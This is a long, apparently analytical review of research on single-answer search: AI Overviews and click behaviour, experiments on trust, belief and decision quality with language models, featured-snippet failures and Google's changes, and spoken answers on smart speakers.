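People will also look through several answers when the page offers them. Wu and colleagues gave a third group five short answers in a box that they could click through one at a time. In about half of those sessions, people looked at all five, and the average was just over four answers per session. They spent four to five seconds on each answer they viewed, compared with less than a second and a half on each ordinary result below the box.

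### Browsing with and without an AI Overview

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examines how people search at home, using the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. They made nearly 69,000 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the overview in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

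The 1% is the most striking of these numbers, since those links are the obvious way to check an overview. It may be slightly low, because Pew counted only the first three links. The 15% matters as much, because even without an overview, most visits to a results page didn't lead to any page listed on it. People searched again, went to another site or stopped.

The overview didn't necessarily cause the gap in click rates between 8% and 15%. Google showed overviews for 60% of searches beginning with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" will click through to the site, whereas someone who asks what day Easter falls on may need only a line of text. Pew also had to rerun the March searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some of the pages will have differed from what people originally saw.

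Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and wording of each query and for differences between people. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared, though the drop was somewhat smaller for long queries. People were also still more likely to end their session, though this increase was much smaller for queries phrased as questions. Chapekis and colleagues do not describe these associations as cause and effect. Two queries of the same length and form can still come from people who want very different things.

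### Hiding the overview at random

A field experiment avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. More than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. A control group saw Google as usual.

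Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.61 clicks per search to outside websites when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it was visible, a 38% drop. The share of searches with no outside click rose from 54% to 72%. On searches that had no overview to hide, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overview caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

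The whole effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. Hiding overviews that Google had placed lower down changed nothing. This fits with position bias, but Google chose the placement and may put overviews lower for queries where people were going to click anyway.

The lost clicks don't seem to simply reflect trust in AI. Clicks didn't fall clearly more among people who had said at the start that they trusted AI-generated information than among those who hadn't. They fell more among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable using AI tools.

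People who saw overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks in other ways. They ran about as many searches as people without overviews, so there is no sign that they were searching again to check the answers. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks. When people who saw overviews did open a page, they spent as long on it as people without overviews did.

Both groups were equally satisfied with Google at the end and found it equally easy to get information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the experience. That seems fair, but a survey after two weeks might not detect a few seconds saved on each search. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, and the experiment didn't test whether either group ended up with more correct answers.

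A third group, whose every search was redirected to Google's AI Mode, made even fewer outside clicks, with 0.36 per search across all queries compared with 0.52 in the control group. They were also much less satisfied, and many dropped out or installed other software to get around the redirection. Those who stayed are unlikely to be typical, and being forced to use a chatbot for everything, including finding a website's front page, is different from choosing to use one.

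### How far does checking fall?

Agarwal and Sen's figures allow a rough estimate of how often people accept a mistake. Suppose every search with an outside click counts as a check, and a check exposes a mistake half the time. People open at least one page in 46% of searches without the overview and 28% with it, so they would accept 77% of mistakes without it and 86% with it. The overview would then mislead fewer people than the list if its error rate were at least about a tenth lower. If a check always exposed the mistake, people would accept 54% of mistakes without the overview and 72% with it, and the overview's error rate would have to be a quarter lower. With the invented rates of 60% and 90%, it had to be a third lower, so those rates may well exaggerate the difference.

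Even this probably overstates how much checking has been lost. With a list, people usually need the first click to get the answer, and only a second click can check it. Without the overview, people made 0.61 clicks per search, of which 0.46 were first clicks, so at most 15% of searches led to a second click. With the overview, people opened a page in 28% of searches, and that page was a second source for anyone who had already read the overview. By this count, people may compare two sources more often with an overview than without one.

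That count makes the overview look better than it should, because some of those people will have skipped it and gone straight to a link. It also leaves out the comparisons people make before they click. Most of the Cornell students glanced at a second result before choosing the first, and the participants in the Covid experiments avoided false results by picking something better from the same page. Click logs don't record these comparisons, which may be the main protection that a list gives. People have less time to make them when an overview takes 59% of their viewing time.

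So people probably often accepted mistakes that weren't obvious even when they had only a list, and adding an overview above it probably makes this more common by less than the fall in clicks suggests. A chatbot that shows no list could increase it further, since people have no other results to glance at. The AI Mode group comes closest to testing this, but too many of its members left for the result to be conclusive.

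## Do people trust one answer more, and do they decide better or worse with it?

Experiments can provide better evidence than clicks and glances of whether people believe an answer and act on it, because researchers choose what each participant sees and usually know which answers are wrong. Clicks and glances don't show whether the woman who asked about Alka-Seltzer believed what she read or then took the tablet.

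Stated trust, belief and decision quality are different measures that are easily confused. Stated trust is how reliable people say an answer is, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Belief is what they think about the subject after reading the answer. Decision quality is whether they make the right choice, for example of a car or a treatment. Someone can call chatbots unreliable and still copy the answer because checking it is tedious. The acceptance rate depends on beliefs and decisions, so a trust rating is only indirect evidence about it.

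### How much people say they trust an answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Everyone read Google's AI-written answers to the same nine questions, such as whether more gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The researchers told one group that AI had written the answers. They showed another group the same words laid out as a featured snippet and said that AI had not written them. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

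People trusted the snippet version more, but only by 0.043 points. In one of the paper's checks, chance alone produced a gap at least that large 27% of the time. People were also slightly more willing to share the snippet version with a friend, by 0.14 points, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and Aral describe this as a comparison between generative and traditional search. But both groups saw a single answer instead of a list, so the experiment tests how the label "AI" affects trust, and that effect appears to be very small.

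Another group saw the AI answers with their source links, which raised trust by 0.09 points compared with the same answers without links. For seven of the questions, the researchers also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02 points. People spent about six seconds longer on each question when there were links, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

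The researchers left out the other two questions because Google's original answers were already faulty. Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article about them.

*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes the finding about links as one of the potentially dangerous effects of AI search on trust. That seems a strong description for an effect of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also received a flat fee for rating answers and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to open the links. Still, the experiment shows that people will trust an answer more for having sources without checking them, which fits with how rarely they click on the links in AI Overviews at home.

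In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared Google with ChatGPT by asking 21 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, to look up three health questions with each, such as "What diseases are airborne?" Participants trusted the information from ChatGPT more, rating it 4.05 out of 5 compared with 3.77 for Google. But they were no keener to use ChatGPT for future health searches, scoring it 3.52 compared with 3.57 for Google.

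The sample was tiny, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. ChatGPT ran a 2023 version of GPT-4 that couldn't search the web. The interviews are more useful than the scores. Participants liked ChatGPT's orderly explanations, and many complained about commercial material in Google's results. Some were also wary of ChatGPT. One had looked up references it supplied and found them all wrong, and another trusted an answer less if it sounded too certain.

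The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Li and Aral kept the words the same and changed the label, whereas Sun and colleagues let everything vary, including the writing, the adverts and the effort involved. People may be slightly suspicious of AI as a source and still find its answers more convincing than a page of links.

### What people believe afterwards

An answer can change someone's mind whether or not they say they trust it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people simulated search results pages about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that emphasised either benefits or harms. A control group saw pages with no summary.

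People's attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. Summaries about harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either when compared separately with the control group. Attitudes moved somewhat more when the summary was at the top instead of in the middle, though this was clear only for summaries about harms.

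General trust in AI mattered in some comparisons. For example, summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who trusted AI. Stated trust and belief are therefore at least loosely connected.

The control page lacked the extra text arguing for one side. An ordinary result making the same argument might have been just as persuasive, so the experiment shows that AI summaries can influence people, but not that they do so more than a list would.

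Epstein and colleagues reported much larger shifts in *The answer bot effect* (2022). They asked Americans to research two candidates for prime minister of Australia and showed some of them answer boxes that favoured one candidate. The boxes moved voting preferences by as much as 39% on the researchers' measure. This is close to a worst case, because the participants began with almost no opinion about the candidates and had no stake in the election. People who have followed a politician for years are probably much harder to sway.

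Even small shifts in belief could add up if everyone gets an answer with the same slant. *The Rise of AI Search* analysed 2.8 million search results collected in 2024 and 2025 and found that the AI responses were less varied than traditional results in every category of information. But these shifts are harmful only if they take people further from the truth or hide a reasonable alternative, and several experiments found that conversations with AI did the opposite.

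*Just the Facts* (2026) includes a new analysis of two 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell by about 17 points more than the control group's in one experiment and 13 in the other. These are large changes for one conversation, but the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, which is different from answering a search query.

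In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues either by talking to a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. The two methods were about equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. The chatbot group should have done worse if hiding the alternatives were enough to leave people badly informed. The trials tested specific claims, so they are weaker evidence on whether people understood the range of opinion on an issue.

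Users also say they learn from chatbots. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that gives voting advice mostly agreed that it had helped them understand politics better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. This is weak evidence, because people who already liked AI or used chatbots every day were more likely to report learning something, and they may just have been more enthusiastic.

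In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested whether people learn less deeply from a model's summary than from ordinary web results. Across seven experiments, people read about everyday topics, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, in one of the two formats and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read summaries reported shallower knowledge and wrote sparser, less original advice, which other people were less inclined to follow. These differences appeared even when both groups had received the same core facts.

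That result is compatible with Luettgau and colleagues' finding, because a person can learn just as many facts from a summary while remembering less about how they fit together, or feeling less able to explain them. That loss is probably acceptable for someone who needs one fact, but more of a problem for someone who will have to make a series of related decisions.

### Choosing a car with a list or a model

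Decision quality is the most useful measure for estimating harm, and measuring it requires a task with a correct answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) built such a task around delivery vehicles. In spring 2023, 90 people recruited online each chose between two SUVs five times. The correct choice was the SUV with more cargo space (with the seats folded down) relative to its length.

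The researchers gave some participants a conventional search engine that returned links. The others had a tool built on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The tool replied in a few sentences and didn't cite sources or remember earlier questions.

The first four choices were between popular models that the tool handled well. The researchers picked the fifth because the tool often got it wrong. It tended to report the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller.

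| | Conventional search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The model's users took about half as long and enjoyed the task far more. On the first four choices they were at least as accurate, since the difference between 92% and 95% could easily be chance. On the fifth, their accuracy halved. Yet they rated the tool's results as no less reliable than the other group rated theirs, so many probably never realised anything had gone wrong.

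The search logs show that 24 of the 51 people using the model received a correct answer to the fifth question and chose correctly. The other 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. The preprint *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) points out that the cargo figure was abnormally small for an SUV, but nobody who saw it asked again.

The gap between that 100% and the list group's 7% failure rate reflects differences between two complete tools, including how often each one gave people bad information. The web has many pages comparing pairs of cars, so the list group could presumably find the right figures. The experiment didn't test what people do when the top link is wrong, so it doesn't show that people are more gullible with models than with lists.

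Other features of the design probably made the failure worse. Participants had just received four good answers, which gave them a reason to trust the fifth. They were paid the same whether they chose well or badly. The tool also had no links to check, unlike today's answer engines. The estimate of what happens when the model errs comes from only one question about one car.

NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making* describes a larger comparison, in which 1,503 people in the United States used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks. They could also visit other websites. *The Decision to Verify*, a research review by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), summarises what appears to be the same experiment, by Kaiser and colleagues, and reports that ChatGPT users visited fewer outside sites and chose just as well.

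The review also covers a study by Liang and colleagues in which people used Bing's chatbot and its ordinary search for 24 tasks. They performed equally well with both, but felt more successful with the chatbot and put in less effort. Saving effort without losing accuracy is a benefit, but the results also suggest that feeling successful is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Highlighting doubtful figures

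Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether a visual warning would help. They asked another 120 people to make three more car choices, this time all using the same language model. One group saw plain text. A second saw red highlighting on any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. A third saw the same red highlighting, with green on the remaining measurements.

The last question was again a trap. Only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red warnings and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among those who put the whole question into their first search, 15 out of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 2 out of 19 without it. Searching again took extra time, but mostly on the question where it was needed.

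The test favoured highlighting. The researchers fed the model correct measurements for every search except the first one on the last question, so anyone who searched again was likely to get the right figures. They also picked an error about which the model was unsure. In real use, a model can be confidently wrong, and then no red would appear to prompt a second search. Even so, more than four in ten people given highlighting chose the wrong car. The researchers had to use GPT-3, an older model than in the first experiment, because the newer one didn't provide its probabilities.

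Highlighting hardly changed how reliable people said the tool was. Average ratings were 4.1 out of 5 without colours and 3.8 or 4.0 with them, and neither difference was statistically significant. If the researchers had measured only trust, they might have concluded that the colours did nothing. Li and Aral similarly marked well-supported statements in green and disputed ones in orange, which lowered trust by 0.16 points. They treat this as a drawback, but it might equally be what a good warning should do, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing whether people made better decisions.

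### Gains when the answer is right, losses when it is wrong

It would explain much of this if people follow a single answer whether it is right or wrong. They would save time and perhaps do slightly better than with a list when the answer is right, but do much worse when it is wrong. A study's overall result would then depend on how often its answers were wrong, so two experiments could reach opposite conclusions even if people behaved the same way in both.

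The car experiment allows a rough estimate of when using the model improves accuracy overall. The model's users gained 3 percentage points in accuracy on the first four choices and lost 46 on the fifth. At those rates, the model would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about 6% of questions, or 3 / (3 + 46), were as hard for it as the fifth. The 3-point gain may be due to chance, in which case there would be no break-even point and the only benefits would be time and convenience.

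But the losses were so much larger partly because people already did well with a list. With ordinary search they were right 92% of the time, so correct answers could raise accuracy by at most 8 points, while wrong ones could lower it by up to 92. On questions that people usually get wrong by themselves, a correct answer can help more.

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions about the Efficacy of Medical Treatments*, Pogacar and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people whether various treatments work, and showed them search results that leaned towards either correct or incorrect information. Without search results, people were right 43% of the time. Mostly correct results raised this to 65% and mostly incorrect ones lowered it to 23%.

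These participants had a list and were still misled, so several links that repeat the same mistake can mislead people much as one answer does. The researchers had deliberately slanted the pages, so the experiment doesn't show how often real results are that bad. It does suggest that the harm comes from wrong information in either format, and that a list helps mainly when some of its entries are right.

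Two studies that Yazan and colleagues review offer some further support. In one, people checked factual claims faster with ChatGPT than with Wikipedia passages and about as accurately overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. In the other, by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with or without an AI system and could consult other sources either way. Those with the AI did so less and were less accurate overall.

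Yazan and colleagues also ran an experiment with a more recent model, GPT-4.1, which could search the web. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. For each person, the chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. Participants could also open a Google search or any other site, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

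People whose general trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but only about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out over all six questions because the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a system that is right much more often, people with more trust should therefore do better on average, though they would still be more likely to be misled when it is wrong.

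Trusting the chatbot too little also led to mistakes. People who thought a question was too difficult for it were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected correct ones, and they did slightly worse over all the questions. Too little trust gets less attention than overreliance, perhaps because it is less newsworthy.

Access to a search engine didn't solve the problem. Checking seemed to be mostly a matter of habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visiting none. More visits to these sites weren't associated with more correct answers. People who consulted other AI tools did better, but not on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so they may have been better at this kind of task anyway.

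Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" They were more likely than the others to agree with its wrong answers, but their accuracy wasn't significantly lower.

The questions were unusually tricky, and some of the official answers are debatable. For example, the chatbot was marked wrong if it said that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, when Estonia gave it a legal basis, instead of 2009, when France recognised it as a right. The researchers had planned to use questions that models were known to have answered badly, but found that current models got most of them right. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong therefore shows how people handle errors, not how well they would do with a current chatbot in ordinary use. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment also can't show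 whether a list of sources would have served people better.

The case for this pattern is reasonable but incomplete. There is good evidence that people often follow wrong answers, but the claim that the losses outweigh the gains depends mainly on the car experiment and probably wouldn't hold for every kind of question.

The pattern also depends on users getting the right answer from a system that can produce it. Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

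When researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with poor ones. The cases were hypothetical, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old. But a more knowledgeable model wouldn't fix this by itself, because the person still has to describe the right symptoms and recognise the right suggestion.

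## What did featured snippets get wrong, and what did Google change?

Featured snippets were the first large trial of giving users a single answer. Google copies them from web pages, so they go wrong when its software chooses a bad page or the wrong lines from a good one.

### The failures of 2017

In early 2017, Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, was lecturing on the Ku Klux Klan when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely. Another student checked his phone and said that Harding and four other presidents had all belonged to the Klan, according to a box at the top of Google's results. The Outline's *Google’s featured snippets are worse than fake news* traced the claim to a Nigerian news site, which had taken it from iloveblackpeople.net. The article's only sources were a Christian nationalist writer and the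 website KKK.org. Shulman said no president had been in the Klan.

The best-known failure came over a weekend that March, after President Trump accused Barack Obama of wiretapping him. When Danny Sullivan asked Google whether Obama was planning a coup, the snippet said Obama might be "in bed with the Communist Chinese" and planning a coup at the end of his term in 2016, although he had already left office. According to 9to5Google's *Fake news in Featured Snippets, and thereby Google Home*, the passage came from the website Secrets of the Fed, which was describing another organisation's video.

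The BBC journalist Rory Cellan-Jones then asked a Google Home speaker, "Is Obama planning a coup?" and it read the same passage aloud. When he typed the question instead, the first ordinary link below the snippet led to an article debunking the claim, according to the BBC's *Google's fake news Snippets*. The correction was visible on the results page without a click, but the speaker read out only the conspiracy theory.

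Google apologised and changed its responses after journalists contacted it. It had responded similarly a few months earlier, when a Guardian writer found that the question "Are women evil?" returned a passage that said they were. Google removed that snippet by hand and left the ordinary search results in place.

### How copied text becomes a wrong answer

Some questions assume something untrue. Google's own example is "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". Its snippet used to give the correct date of Lincoln's assassination without correcting the premise about Snoopy. The software looked for a passage that resembled an answer, and few people write pages to deny that Snoopy killed Lincoln. A question about which presidents were in the Klan has the same problem, because a page that lists five names fits it better than a page about Harding's support for anti-lynching laws.

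Unusual questions are also risky because there may be few good pages about them. In a January 2018 blog post, Google blamed the coup and "women are evil" snippets on giving too little weight to the authority of sources for "rare and fringe queries". Such queries are numerous, since 15% of the searches Google handles each day are new to it. But a shortage of good pages can't fully explain the coup snippet, because Google had found the debunking articles and still put the conspiracy site above them.

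Google can also pick a page because it matches the slant of the question. Google admitted that "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced contradictory snippets, because a page arguing for one side seemed to match that side's wording best. Sullivan wrote in Search Engine Land that this bias makes user complaints less useful. People who ask whether Republicans are fascists may be happy with a snippet that says they are, while those who would object never run the search.

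Google can turn even a good page into a bad answer by taking its words out of context. In 2014, a snippet named Obama as king of the United States. Search Engine Land published an article about the mistake, and Google then began quoting that article as its source. More recently, when Hu and colleagues asked Google whether brie was unsafe in pregnancy, it highlighted "all mould-ripened soft cheeses with a white coating" but not the words "should avoid" just before it, so someone skimming the answer could miss the warning.

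### How often did snippets mislead people?

In *Searching for Representation*, Lurie and Mulligan (2021) tested how Google answers searches for who represents a given place in the US Congress. They asked 150 online workers to look up their representative and used the workers' wording to build typical searches. In May 2020, they ran 1,803 searches about places in California, then repeated them about a week later.

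A top result counted as misleading if it named a single California representative who was either the wrong one or only one of several for that area. Obviously irrelevant results, such as job adverts, didn't count. Snippets that came first were misleading 16% of the time in the first round and 17% in the second, compared with 7% in both rounds for ordinary results that came first. Overall, 12% of searches had a misleading top result.

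Los Angeles County, for example, had 18 congressional districts, but the snippet often named only Jimmy Gomez. For San Diego, which had five, Google favoured Scott Peters. Lurie and Mulligan suspect this was because one sentence on the Wikipedia page for his district mentioned "San Diego" seven times. The page explained that the district covered only part of the city, but the snippet left that out. The mistake matters because congressional offices often ignore people from other districts.

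Lurie and Mulligan partly blame Google's reliance on Wikipedia, which supplied most of the snippets. But in their counts, snippets from Wikipedia were misleading about as often as snippets from other sites, around 16% of the time. Using different sources might not have helped much, because a single name can't be a complete answer for a place with several representatives.

The gap between 16% and 7% doesn't prove that snippets more than doubled the risk, because Google chose which searches got a snippet and some of the ordinary top results were lookup tools that named nobody. Lists also led to errors, as workers in the initial survey who saw several representatives often wrote down the first one, Nancy Pelosi. The workers earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so they may have been more careless than someone who needed to find their representative.

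In *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, Strzelecki and Rutecka found that Wikipedia supplied about 30% of the snippets in their Polish data, twenty times as many as the next site. Only about a tenth of the searches contained a question word, and many paired a subject with a word such as "symptoms" or "price". Wikipedia was also the top source in all six languages they compared in *Featured Snippets Comparison in Six European Languages* (2021).

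The Polish study treated snippets as very likely to be correct because Google took them from highly ranked, trusted pages, but it didn't check the answers. In the California audit, however, Lurie and Mulligan found that snippets taken from Wikipedia misled people even though no Wikipedia article gave the wrong representative.

### Two early audits of health snippets

Health researchers reached mixed conclusions. *Dr. Google Will See You Now* (Scull, 2020) examined the sources Google used for the ten most common health searches of 2018 and found that their quality varied. Hu and colleagues later cited this result as showing that most of the sources were reliable, while *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks* (Nguyen, 2021) cited it as showing that they were not. Ten searches are too few to settle the matter.

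Nguyen compared 46 snippets about ten prescription drugs with patient guides approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Two pharmacists scored each snippet's accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, where 2 meant 26% to 50% accurate or complete. The average was 2.4 for accuracy and 1.9 for completeness. All eight snippets about how to take a drug got the lowest score on both.

These scores probably make the snippets look worse than they were. A few lines can't reproduce a patient guide, and Nguyen says that vague wording and missing details lowered the accuracy scores too. So a snippet that scored 1 didn't necessarily contain false advice, though someone starting a new medicine could still have missed an important instruction.

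Google preferred to cite a 2017 test by Stone Temple, a marketing agency, which found 97.4% accuracy. That test combined snippets with answers from Google's database of established facts, so it provides little evidence of how accurate snippets were on instructions for taking medicines.

### Comparing snippets with AI Overviews

Hu and colleagues audited snippets, AI Overviews and ordinary links for the same set of questions. They took 1,037 questions about pregnancy and baby care from a public collection of Bing searches and added 471 variants of yes-or-no questions, worded neutrally or asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe". Google showed an overview for 84% of the full set and a snippet for 33%.

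| | Featured snippets | AI Overviews | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that address every part of the question | 89% | 97% | not assessed |
| Answers that suggest consulting a health professional | 7% | 11% | not assessed |
| Links to health sites | 67% | 66% | 50% |
| Links to business or shopping sites | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Links to low-credibility sites, among the most common sites | 9% | 17% | 35% |

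About a third of the paired snippets and overviews were inconsistent with each other, and the share rose to 41% when the researchers compared only the text that Google had highlighted, so people who skim may see more conflicting advice. Questions beginning with "when" had the most problems, with mismatched numbers in 57% of pairs. For yes-or-no questions, 11% of pairs flatly contradicted each other. In one pair, the overview described lunch meat as generally safe in pregnancy and recommended heating it, while the snippet described deli meat as unsafe.

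The researchers didn't determine which answer was right, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Some of the mismatches are also mild, including one where both statements can be true. The overview said most babies can start cereal at around six months, while the snippet said a child can eat foods including infant cereal by seven or eight months.

Hu and colleagues are concerned by the lack of safety warnings, but they acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need them. A parent asking how long baby acne lasts may not need advice to see a doctor. Warnings were more common in answers to questions about whether something was safe: 13% to 21% of overviews and 4% to 10% of snippets explicitly urged people to consult a professional.

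The finding that snippets relied more on commercial sites is weaker than it looks. The researchers sorted sites into categories using a commercial web filter, which classed NHS Inform, Scotland's public health information service, as a business. That site accounts for about 15 of the 59 snippets in the business and shopping categories. Without NHS Inform, those categories make up 9% of snippets, compared with 7% of ordinary links, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

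The credibility ratings favour snippets more clearly. The researchers rated the most common sites by type and put social media and online shops in the lowest group. These made up 35% of ordinary links but only 9% of snippet sources. A site's type doesn't show whether a particular page is right, but on these questions, a randomly chosen ordinary link was more likely to lead to a low-rated site than the snippet's link was.

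### What Google changed

In April 2017, Google estimated that about 0.25% of daily searches were returning offensive or clearly misleading content. That would be 12.5 million searches a day, based on Sullivan's assumption of five billion daily searches. Google adjusted its ranking to favour more authoritative pages, though Poynter (2017) found its explanation of how it did this rather vague.

Google also gave its quality raters, the people it pays to assess search results, more detailed examples of hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories. Raters' scores help Google judge whether a change to its software is an improvement, but they don't directly move individual pages up or down. Google gave users a clearer feedback link under each snippet, with labelled categories for reporting problems.

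Google also holds snippets to a stricter standard than ordinary results. Under its policy, they shouldn't contradict well-established or expert consensus on civic, medical, historical or scientific subjects. Lurie and Mulligan argue that this standard is for removing bad snippets rather than choosing good ones, and that it leaves much of the checking to users.

In August 2022, Google announced that it was using a language model called MUM to check callouts before showing them. A callout is the short answer in large type above some snippets, such as "8 and ⅓ minutes" for a question about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. The system checks whether other high-quality sources agree with the callout, even if they word it differently.

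Checking for consensus helps when one page has an unusual figure, but it can't catch every kind of mistake. Reliable sources all agree on when Lincoln was shot, so Google needed a separate way to detect the false premise that Snoopy shot him. They would also agree that Jimmy Gomez represented part of Los Angeles County, so the check might not catch an incomplete answer.

Google reported that it had trained its systems to show 40% fewer featured snippets for questions with false premises. It also began warning people when it had little confidence in the overall quality of the results for a search, while still showing them the list of results.

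### What outsiders could check

Anyone could repeat a search that had given a bad answer and see whether the snippet had changed. They could also open the source page, as The Outline did with the claim about the Klan. The Outline also found that a snippet about the food additive MSG, taken from a conspiracy site, disappeared within five days. User feedback may have led to its removal, but snippets also change for other reasons.

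The overall error rate was much harder to establish. Margolis (2017), reporting for NPR, asked Google how many searches included snippets and how many of those snippets might be wrong. A spokesperson couldn't provide either number. None of the audits above ran the same searches before and after one of Google's changes, so they can't show whether mistakes became less common.

The 40% reduction is equally hard to assess. Google didn't publish the test questions, how many bad snippets it started with or how many useful ones it lost. If 1,000 searches with false premises used to produce a snippet, 600 still would. It was also unclear what people would see instead. Google described withholding the snippet, while Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* reported that Google would ignore the part about Snoopy and answer the rest.

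### Which lessons apply to generated answers?

Systems that generate answers from web pages face some of the same problems, because they also have to interpret the question and find good sources. They can accept a false premise, rely on a bad page when little else is available, or leave out a condition that a good page includes. The California audit shows that reputable sources don't guarantee a sound answer. Correcting the examples journalists find also doesn't reveal how many similar mistakes remain.

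Errors are harder to trace in a generated answer than in a featured snippet. A snippet quotes one page, so anyone can see where a mistake came from, and Google can remove the mistake by no longer quoting that page. A false sentence in an AI Overview may come from one of several sources, from the way the model combined them, or from the model itself.

But a language model can give the right answer without finding a page that states it. It could give the answer Shulman wanted from Google, that there was no evidence that any president had been in the Klan. It can also tell someone in Los Angeles County that there are several districts and ask for a street address, which would avoid the mistake snippets kept making.

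## What changes when the answer is spoken?

A person reading an answer can skim it, reread a line that seemed odd and follow a link. A listener hears the words in order, at a speed the device sets, and has to remember the beginning to compare it with the end. Even if a smart speaker names its source, the listener still needs a phone or computer to look at the page.

### How long a list takes to read aloud

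People usually speak at about 150 words a minute. A search result has a title, a site name and a line or two of text, or roughly 40 words, so reading one aloud takes about 16 seconds and reading ten takes about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants looked over results on a screen at a speed that would cover ten in under 15 seconds, so listening would take more than ten times as long.

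Glancing at the next result on a screen takes about a second. A listener has to listen to the first result for 16 seconds before hearing the second, and wait nearly two and a half minutes to hear the tenth, by which time they have probably forgotten the first. Few people would put up with this, so designers usually choose one answer. *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant* (Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, 2021) compares giving a single answer to Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which takes people straight to the first page on the list.

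Ten results take too long to read aloud, but two or three may not. The earlier query had three possible meanings (60%, 30% and 10% likely). If a speaker read one result for each, in that order, and let people interrupt, they would finish hearing the right one after 24 seconds on average. A single answer would take 16 seconds but help only 60% of them.

### Answers to questions nobody asked

Software has to turn a spoken query into text before the search engine can use it, a step that typed queries don't need. A mistake in that step can produce a good answer to a question the person didn't ask.

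To test their equipment, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos used one Amazon program to read 144 trending topics aloud and another to transcribe the audio. The second program transcribed 77% of the topics exactly right. Most of its mistakes involved slang or names, such as "Just in May" for Dustin May. People who listened to the recordings thought that even the mistranscribed topics were mostly pronounced correctly, so the errors came mainly from the transcription. The test was hard because each topic was spoken without a surrounding sentence to provide context.

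A phone or tablet can show the words it has recognised, so the person can spot any mistake. With a smart speaker, often the only clue is that the answer sounds odd.

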